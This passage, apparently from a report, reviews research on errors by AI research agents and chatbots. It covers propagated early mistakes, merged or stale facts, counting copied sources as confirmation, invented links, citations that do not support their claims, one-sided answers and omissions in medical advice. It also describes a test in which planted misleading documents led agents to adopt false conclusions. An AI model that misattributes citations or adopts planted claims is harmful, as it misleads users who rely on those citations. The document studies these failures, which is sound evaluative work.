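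The 25 altered questions tested whether an agent could recognise that a question had no answer. Gemini answered all of them anyway. Salesforce's agent correctly reported no answer for 20, but it also failed on all 25 hard questions that had a short, definite answer, so its caution wasn't much use. OpenAI's agent got seven right in each group.

### How an early mistake carries forward

At most 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier error, but this figure doesn't capture all propagation, because the table counts false claims that follow from other false claims as grounding errors. Zhan and colleagues traced these claims by linking each error to any earlier one that implied it. They could do this for only three agents, because the others don't show enough of their intermediate work. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third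 of the run.

Early errors have more steps left to affect, so some of that skew would appear even if they were no worse than late ones. The links are also only possible causes, since two similar false claims may both come from the same misread page rather than one causing the other.

Early material carries extra weight even when it is correct. The agents used fewer passages from the later stages of their research, sometimes even as the passages they retrieved became more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an "Anchor Effect". The football trial would have been less likely to reach the report if the coach's agent had found it in its last search rather than its first.

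A better model may not solve this. The researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and reran 20 questions. The share of propagated errors that came late in the run hardly changed (43.4% against 42.7%), nor did the share of used evidence that came from the early stage (38.9% against 39.4%). The test covered only one agent and one upgrade, but it suggests that how an agent passes notes between steps matters as well as which model writes them.

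### Merging facts into a false one

Two true facts from different sources can become a false claim when a model joins them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots' answers to news questions by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, contains several examples. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Microsoft's Copilot implied a causal link between the controversy and his resignation as an adviser to President Trump. Both were real events. Copilot attributed the link to the German broadcaster ZDF, but the page it cited was a photo gallery that didn't address the question.

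AI systems can merge numbers in the same way. ChatGPT's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events "analyzed" in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%. These numbers all came from one article. When the numbers come from two articles, a reader who opens either one will find a figure that matches the answer.

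Controlled studies also found high error rates when older models summarised several documents at once. In *From Single to Multi* (2024), Belem, Maekawa and colleagues had five models summarise what a set of news articles or conversations said about a given topic. On average, up to 75% of a summary's content was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more likely towards the end. The figure is mainly of historical interest, because 75% is the top of the range and the models are now more than two years old.

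### Hiding a disagreement

When sources conflict, a model can write a smooth account that mentions only one side. In a simple case from the EBU study, the Czech public radio broadcaster found that Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue that LLMs tend to hide disagreements between sources by averaging them out, and to give the majority view too much space. They propose representing each document as a set of beliefs, combining these with a formula that keeps track of conflicts, and only then asking an LLM to put the result into words. Combining the beliefs in a separate step worked consistently, whereas only some sufficiently large models did as well when they combined the views themselves.

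*MODS* (2025) describes a different remedy for debated questions. Each document gets its own LLM "speaker", and a moderator LLM asks the speakers tailored questions and records their perspectives in an outline before anything is written up. This gives a minority source a place in the outline however many documents disagree with it.

Neither method helps if the search never finds the disagreement. In *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) had a system answer each of a set of real questions from transplant patients using several hospitals' handbooks, and found that the answer could change with the handbook. With better retrieval, they found far more disagreement between the handbooks than earlier estimates had suggested. A patient whose chatbot retrieves only one handbook would get an answer that is faithful to it, with no sign that another hospital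 advises something else.

### Counting copies as confirmation

Three reports of the same event are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear when the event happened as when it didn't. If the odds start out even, one report makes the event 75% likely. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. But if two of the three are rewrites of the first, the probability is still 75%. News outlets often reprint or rework the same agency story, so a model that counts each page as independent evidence will often be too confident.

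In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), the small models Llama 3.2 and phi4 judged claims by the number of reports, even with a note that the reports shared a source. A table showing where each report came from worked better than an instruction for Llama 3.2 and Gemini Flash, but neither the table nor the instruction affected phi4. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that instructions can also make a model discount evidence that isn't a copy.

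Copies are hard to find and remove before the model sees them. A text-similarity check in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* never detected a copy that an LLM had rewritten. Checking whether each report added new names or quotations worked better. It cut the share of false claims that a judge model accepted because of reworded copies from 67% to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test. However, it detected only 17% of the naturally occurring articles that derived from a shared source. Missing even one copy in ten can make a single source look like two.

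More capable models may do better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are sensitive to at least some forms of shared sourcing. It also points out that teams of agents have the same problem, because three agents that share a search tool or document collection give much less independent information than three separate answers suggest.

Repetition may affect which evidence reaches a report. Zhan and colleagues compared small and large groups of passages among the most relevant quarter that each agent retrieved. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. The researchers call this "Homogeneity Bias", a preference for material that many pages repeat. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because a group counted as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, which gave larger groups more chances to count.

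### Mixing old information with new

A synthesis can also combine statements that were true at different times. In May 2025, one Copilot answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS described Francis as the current pope but also included his death on 21 April. Another answer, about bird flu, described a vaccine trial as "underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006.

Other errors in the EBU study are harder to spot. Just after an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey estimated that the death toll could be between 10,000 and 100,000. Perplexity later gave this range to the Italian broadcaster Rai and described the figures as not officially confirmed. It didn't explain that they were an early projection, so a reader could easily have taken them for a count awaiting confirmation.

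A model can also get the order of events wrong. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer considered the error unfair to the police because it made them look slower to act than they were.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

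For the EBU study, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 3,062 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters generated the answers in May and June 2025. The headline percentages cover only the 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions, not the answers to extra questions that some broadcasters added.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. For accuracy, "significant" meant that an error could materially mislead the reader. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and included claims the cited page didn't support and answers with no links. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and 14% lacked context a reader needed.

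Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Without it, the overall rate falls from 31% to 18%. The test may have made Gemini look worse, because each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by writing "according to" the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles. Rates of accuracy problems varied less, from 18% to 22% across the four chatbots.

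Excluding sourcing issues, "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had the highest rate of significant issues, at 48% of answers. The rate was 47% for the question about the Myanmar death toll, 46% for why the US bombed Yemen and for how Trump calculated his tariffs, and 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The rates were lowest for how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup (9%) and where Elon Musk comes from (14%).

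These results fit the errors described above. The hard questions involve changing facts, several actors or contested opinions, so the chatbot has to reconcile its sources. Even a question with a short answer can be hard. The Myanmar death toll and the number of World Cup hosts are both single numbers, but the death toll differs between articles from different days.

The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Missing context fell from 22% to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, but Perplexity and ChatGPT, which used GPT-4o both times, did not.

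The two rounds aren't entirely comparable. The BBC used paid versions of three of the products in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably hides some of the progress. But the second round had fewer of the breaking stories that chatbots handle badly, because organising so many broadcasters meant fixing the questions further in advance.

The choice of questions also limits how widely the main result applies. The organisers started from real searches by the public and chose the 30 topics covered by the most broadcasters. They didn't look for difficult questions, but they didn't try to represent everything people ask chatbots about the news either. A set with more questions like the one about the World Cup would have produced a lower rate.

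The test is also limited because many of the broadcasters lifted their usual blocks on AI companies reading their websites. In everyday use, the chatbots would have had to answer without those articles, possibly from weaker sources.

The journalists were also judging how chatbots handled their own employers' work. The organisers removed the chatbots' names and had the ratings checked, but the share of answers with a significant issue still ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Differences in language, available sources and reviewers' strictness could each explain part of that gap.

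### One misleading source

All the errors so far can happen even when every source is sound. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unsound sources. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, each run on three different models, and added documents that looked credible but supported a false conclusion to the material the agents could search.

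Without these documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusion. With one document available, an average of 54.7% adopted the conclusion as their own finding. Reports that only mentioned or rejected the claim did not count as adopting it. More documents made little difference, and the average peaked at 61.0% with three. Counting copies therefore can't be the main explanation here, since one source was usually enough.

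Timing mattered much more. The agent adopted the conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the misleading material was there before the research began, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote the report. An agent that meets a false claim early may still find something that contradicts it. This result seems to conflict with the Anchor Effect, in which early material has the advantage. The difference is probably because Zhu and colleagues gave the late documents directly to the agent as it started to write, whereas a page from a late search competes with all the notes the agent has already made.

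A model could recognise a document as false when asked to check it, and still rely on it when writing a report. Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that five models with web search had all classed as misleading, and those five included the three models that ran the agents.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers made sure that misleading material was available. Some of the false conclusions also concerned methods or events that don't exist, so an agent may find no page that contradicts them. In another respect, the test may have been too easy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt an error more readily when it matches an answer they already consider plausible, and Zhu and colleagues did not choose their false conclusions on that basis.

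Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three. The researchers couldn't add pages to its web search, so they supplied the documents as a user would. An agent might reasonably give more weight to its user's files than to a page it finds online.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on one of the open-source agents. They instructed it to verify important claims before relying on them, and they had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Depending on the model, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion with no defence, compared with 15% to 62% with both. For the weakest model, both defences together worked less well than either alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same material and found the misleading documents again.

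## Citations that do not support the claims attached to them

A citation should let a reader check a claim without redoing the research. Suppose the coach's report on ankle braces contains the sentence "Braces halve the risk of a sprain in footballers", followed by a link. To find out whether the link backs the sentence, he would have to ask four questions in order:

1. Does the link work?
2. Does the source exist, or did the model make it up?
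3. Is the source about ankle braces and sprains?
4. Does it support this sentence?

A trial of braces in basketball players would pass the first three tests but fail the fourth. AI systems do well on the first test and much worse on the last, which takes the most careful reading.

A source that passes all four checks can still be unreliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found no benchmark that tests the full chain from the claim to the citation to the passage to the reliability of the source.

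### Dead and invented links

A link can fail because the page no longer exists or because the model invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to tell the two apart. They called a dead link "stale" if the archive had ever saved the page and "hallucinated" if it had not.

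In a test of ten systems on 100 research questions, 5.4% to 18.5% of the links in their answers were dead, depending on the system, and 3.0% to 13.3% were hallucinated. Both of the highest rates came from the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied 113 links per question. All the dead links from four OpenAI models were hallucinated, which suggests that these models sometimes wrote addresses without taking them from search results. The samples were small, though. GPT-4.1 gave 336 links, of which about 18 were dead.

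Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that do a single search (10.7% against 4.8%). The difference mostly reflects one product, Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented links less often (3.5%) than the single-search models did on average.

These systems are all old. A second test covered the somewhat newer GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from 32 fields. Of 168,021 links, 8.2% were dead, and the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

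The number of invented links is less certain than the number of dead ones. The archive is incomplete, so some links to pages that once existed will count as invented. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but this error inflates them.

Invented sources have got lawyers into trouble in court, but they are the easiest citation failure to fix, because a program can test a link without understanding the page. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their answers, the share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The checker couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links the models proposed, often because a website blocked it. About 11% of a sample of these were dead, so the true rates are probably one or two percentage points higher. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano,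 improved less because it kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

### From a working link to a supported claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether the links worked, whether the pages were on topic and whether they supported the claims. They had 14 models write cited reports, using 130 research questions. A program matched each sentence to its citations and fetched the pages, and an LLM judge then decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for half of the models:

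| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94% for working links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% for whether the cited source supported the claim. The three open-source models produced a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions.

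Onweller and colleagues call the last measure "factual accuracy", but it measures whether a claim is faithful to the cited page, not whether the claim is true. A claim also fails if the judge is uncertain.

The support scores may be too low because the program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage, including any the model had not meant it to cover. The scores could also be too low if the support judge read only part of each page. The relevance judge saw at most 5,000 characters of each page, and the paper doesn't give a limit for the support judge. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that checking only the start of a source inflates the rate of unsupported citations severalfold.

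Other methods give higher scores. Rao and colleagues quote citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench, an earlier benchmark that supplied some of the questions for this study. The order of the three tests is therefore better established than the exact level of support.

Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, compared every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, whether or not it cited that source for the statement. This exposes misattributions. For example, the coach's report might make three statements and list three sources:

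| Statement | Source it cites | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Braces reduce sprains in basketball players | Trial | Trial, guideline |
| Braces don't weaken the ankle | Trial | Guideline, news article |
| A brace costs about $30 | News article | None |

Citation accuracy is the share of citations that are correct. Only the first of the three citations is correct, so the accuracy is 1/3. Citation thoroughness is the share of possible correct citations that the report made. The last column shows four matches between statements and sources, and the report cited one of them, so the thoroughness is 1/4. The list includes support for the second statement, but a reader who followed that statement's link wouldn't find it.

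Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to the versions of public search and research products available in August 2025. The questions included 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields contributed the rest. The researchers counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against.

| System | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers to debate questions |
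|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| YouChat ARI | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 69.7% |

The paper reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80%, a range that excludes GPT-5's ordinary web search. An LLM judge made roughly 80,000 comparisons of statements with sources, and its verdicts on 100 of them correlated only moderately with people's (0.62). Small differences between systems therefore mean little.

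Some of the paper's other results are hard to reconcile. It reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements in answers from Perplexity's deep research had no support from any listed source. But those answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations, so if 58% of the citations were accurate, each answer had three or four accurate ones on average. Both percentages can be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant, or if a few statements had several accurate citations each.

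### More searching and more citations

Reports can get worse as an agent does more research. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are actions such as running a web search, for two models. The share of claims with support fell for both:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
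| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 42%, is in percentage points. The shares of citations with working links and with relevant content both stayed above 92%, so a reader who only glanced at the cited pages would not notice the decline.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, in which models confuse facts from different sources as the number of sources grows. Another possibility is that a report based on two searches makes fewer and more general claims, which are easier to support. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

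The individual figures are also less reliable than the trend. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, which is well above its scores here at 100 and 150 calls.

A long list of citations is not evidence of quality. GPT-5 Mini gave more citations than most models in the main test but had the lowest support score of the 11 closed models. In the larger test by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, but GPT-5.1's links were twice as likely to be dead.

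### One-sided answers

An answer with accurate citations can still mislead by citing only one side. Venkit and colleagues found that every deep research system they tested, except YouChat's ARI, gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. When they asked GPT-5 deep research about the same debate from opposite directions, each answer favoured the side that the question implied.

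The debate questions were leading, and someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels is arguably asking for only one side of the argument. But a reader who checks the citations won't find the evidence for the other side.

Deep research made the answers less overconfident. Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as overconfident if it was one-sided and written in the most confident tone on a five-point scale. Perplexity's ordinary search gave overconfident answers to 81.6% of debate questions, compared with 5.6% for its deep research mode.

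### Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, so many people see AI citations without choosing to use a chatbot. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them (13.7%) produced an Overview. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for others.

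The researchers saved each Overview and the pages it cited, typically eight. An LLM, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the pages its Overview cited. It gave each of the 98,020 claims one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
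| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less precise terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (a page gave this time for 2025) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (another page gave 2023) |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (a page described a flyby) |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

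The last three labels add up to 11.0%, which Xu and colleagues count as inconsistent with the cited pages.

"Omitted" here describes claims that the Overview added without support. The study did not look for errors of omission.

About 58% of Overviews contained at least one claim inconsistent with the sources. If errors occurred independently, a rate of 11% across an average of 13 claims would put that share at about 78%, so the errors must cluster. In 205 Overviews, fewer than half of the claims were consistent with the sources, and 64 of those Overviews had no consistent claims.

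The 11% may be too high because Xu and colleagues didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of citations. Some claims marked "Omitted" may have come from those pages. They calculated that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if the missing pages supported every "Incorrect" or "Omitted" claim in the Overviews that cited any of them. That assumption is very generous because many of those claims contradicted a page they did collect.

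In another respect, the test was lenient, because it accepted support from any page the Overview cited, even if the link beside the claim led elsewhere. It would therefore not flag the coach's second statement, that braces do not weaken the ankle.

Two people checked the claims that the LLM extracted from 100 Overviews. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the LLM had missed 273 facts, or about one in six. The same two people then checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. The other two were too favourable to the Overview.

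This is good agreement, but one of the mistakes was among only 20 "Clear" verdicts, and "Clear" covers most of the data. If 5% of the claims that passed were unsupported, the overall rate would be around 15%, not 11%. The annotators also worked from the pages that the LLM matched to each claim, so they may have missed support that it overlooked elsewhere.

### Differences between topics

Part of the large difference between topics came from the study's method. Only 48.2% of climate claims were consistent with their sources because many of the searches were for weather forecasts, and the temperature on the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. Searches about school closures caused a similar problem in jobs and education. After Xu and colleagues removed such searches from three other categories, every category except climate scored between 85.9% and 94.8%. Health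 scored highest, followed by politics (93.7%) and science (91.8%).

Claims that cited more credible websites were hardly more likely to be supported by them. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using existing credibility ratings. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.645 for the ordinary results on the first page, but the correlation between source credibility and support for claims was only about 0.045.

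The high score for health is weak evidence because it comes from only 74 Overviews. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, studied health in much more detail in September 2026 and found far worse results. They entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, into Google, and 96.4% produced an Overview. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The Overview recommended keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

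A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Overviews with no citations at all were more common for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Agnoli and colleagues used longer, more complicated questions and required each statement to be supported by a page cited for that statement. Their checking model, HallOumi, was also too strict. Its verdicts differed from people's on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases it rejected a statement that people accepted. The 56.7% is already corrected for the model's mistakes, but a correction based on 100 statements is imprecise.

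### More correct answers, weaker support

An AI system can get more answers right while its citations get worse. Oumi, the start-up that makes HallOumi, tested Google's AI Overviews for *The New York Times*, whose article the Miami Herald republished as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, an OpenAI collection of factual questions with known answers, in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The article reported that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

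Oumi's own account gives a slightly different meaning to the last two figures. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that they come from 158 questions for which the company had usable Overviews and sources in both rounds:

| Result for the 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
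| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are therefore shares of all answers. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. The increase is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 158 questions.

An Overview counted as correct if it answered the question, but as fully supported only if its sources backed every claim in it. If an Overview gave the right year for a museum's opening and added an unsupported detail about the building, it counted as correct but not fully supported. A model that adds more details will do worse on this measure even if its main answers are better sourced.

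Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, not the whole pages. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other text. This narrower comparison may help explain why Oumi found support for 67% of claims with Gemini 3, while Xu and colleagues found support for 89%.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second point is fair. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so ordinary searches should produce fewer errors. On the first point, Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the test are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores.

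Neither objection explains much of the decline in support. A wrong answer in SimpleQA can make a correct Overview look incorrect, but it doesn't affect whether the cited passage contains the Overview's claim. The questions were also the same in both rounds. It is more relevant that Oumi sells tools for building models like the one that judged support, and that Webb describes a manual check of only 25 correct Overviews.

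Some incorrect answers linked to poor sources and others to good ones. One AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year is 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that did not give the date, an imprecise travel blog and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Another said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's website, which lists him as a member.

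### Why a true claim still needs a good citation

A bad citation matters even when the answer is right, because the reader doesn't know that the answer is right. As Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the *New York Times* article, "how can you know it is true? How can you check?"

A citation that doesn't support its claim is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In Oumi's larger Gemini 3 sample of 1,609 Overviews, about 88% of unsupported claims came from Overviews that had answered the question correctly, compared with about 94% of supported claims. A reader who rejected every Overview with an unsupported claim would therefore throw away many correct answers. To find out which ones were wrong, they would have to search again, which the citation was meant to spare them.

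Agnoli and colleagues likewise found no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' standards. This shows that good citations are a poor guide to the overall quality of medical answers. They may still help in judging a single claim, since the study measured the accuracy of whole answers.

A good source also provides details that the claim leaves out. Suppose braces do halve the risk of sprains in footballers, but the coach's link leads to the basketball trial. He can't find out what kind of brace the footballers wore or whether they had been injured before. If he forwards the report to the club's doctor, she may open the link, see that the trial was in basketball players and dismiss a true claim. Many readers never open the link, so a bad citation reassures them as much as a good one.

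*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, has an LLM judge decide whether the cited source supports a claim and, separately, whether the available evidence as a whole does. The judge may not use additional sources to excuse a bad citation, so a claim can be judged correct even when its citation fails.

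## Errors in advice

No document settles what a person should do. Suppose a man asks a chatbot instead of a doctor, "I've sprained my ankle. What can I take so I can play on Saturday?" A good adviser would ask whether he can put weight on the foot and whether he has any allergies. They wouldn't assume the injury is a sprain, and would consider an X-ray as well as a painkiller. If he also asked about sick pay, they would look up the current rule in the country where he works. A model can fail at any of these points, and he may never find out, because his ankle could still hurt on Saturday for many reasons.

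### Facts the user leaves out

A chatbot has only what the user types, and people often don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied the consequences in 1,298 UK adults. Participants read scenarios about a patient at home. For each scenario, they chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

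The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

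Part of the drop came from what people typed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later, sometimes because the model had asked. Some users also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

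An even larger part came afterwards, when participants' answers left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The conversations gave them little help in choosing. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

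The conversations date from August to October 2024, so these models are more than two years old, and current ones would probably score higher on their own. Whether people would do better with them is less clear, because gaps in the models' medical knowledge weren't the main obstacle. Tests with simulated users can't settle this. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and it had trouble with different scenarios than they did.

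Compared with experts, models seem to be worse at questioning a patient than at choosing a treatment. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 models, eight psychiatric experts and 14 trainees conducted simulated psychiatric consultations. For interviewing, which included how efficiently they gathered information, the experts' ratings averaged 4.25 and the best model's 3.72. For appropriateness of treatment, the experts averaged 2.96 and the best model 3.48. On five objective measures of clinical competence, though, even the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points.

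### Missing an option

A model that has all the facts can still leave out the most important step. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests for this using questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. The researchers changed details to protect patients and added information where a case was unclear. The figures below come from the 2026 version of their paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

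The benchmark has 100 core cases in ten specialties. Each case has ten variants, which change details such as the patient's medical history without changing the right advice. The researchers collected suggestions from eight LLMs and merged them into a list of 4,249 actions an adviser might recommend. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action, which produced 12,747 annotations.

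Actions are rated from 1 to 9. For a simple urinary tract infection, a standard antibiotic would get a high rating and an opioid a low one. An answer has the potential for severe harm if it omits an action rated 9 or recommends one rated 1, and all three doctors agreed on that severity. An LLM matches each answer to the list of actions.

Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent LLMs and four clinical AI tools, which search medical sources before they answer. The systems' advice had the potential to cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on which one was used. The clinical tools had the lowest rates and did not differ significantly from one another. AMBOSS, which sells one of the four, says its product had the 2.9% rate. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

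Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. Wu and colleagues point out that every LLM they evaluated did better than this, and a patient who can't see a specialist may well be choosing between a chatbot and no advice.

The weakest model's 24.6% rate of severe errors looks worse against the same baseline. Doing nothing can only cause errors of omission, so the baseline implies that only about 37% of cases contained an action that all three doctors considered critical. If four-fifths of the weakest model's severe errors were omissions, it missed a critical action in roughly half of those cases. The best tool missed a critical action in at most 8% of them.

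Some omissions occur because a model's answer is too short, not because the model lacks the relevant information. Prompting for complete recommendations raised the scores of general-purpose LLMs but lowered those of the clinical tools, possibly because the tools already had detailed instructions from their developers. All the systems did worse on the variants than on the originals, even though a specialist would have given the same advice for both.

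The exact rates depend on the marking. The LLM grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. But the list of actions came from eight LLMs, so it may lack actions that none of them suggested, and the test can't penalise a model for omitting those. The cases are also harder than most, because a doctor had already decided to consult a specialist. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of harm to real patients.

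Another benchmark, *IatroBench*, supports the finding that omissions are the larger problem. All six models had a higher average score for omission harm than for commission harm. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 2.28 and 0.60. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, 0.79, but it also did the grading. Bias towards its own answers could explain its low score, but not why every model scored higher for omission than for commission.

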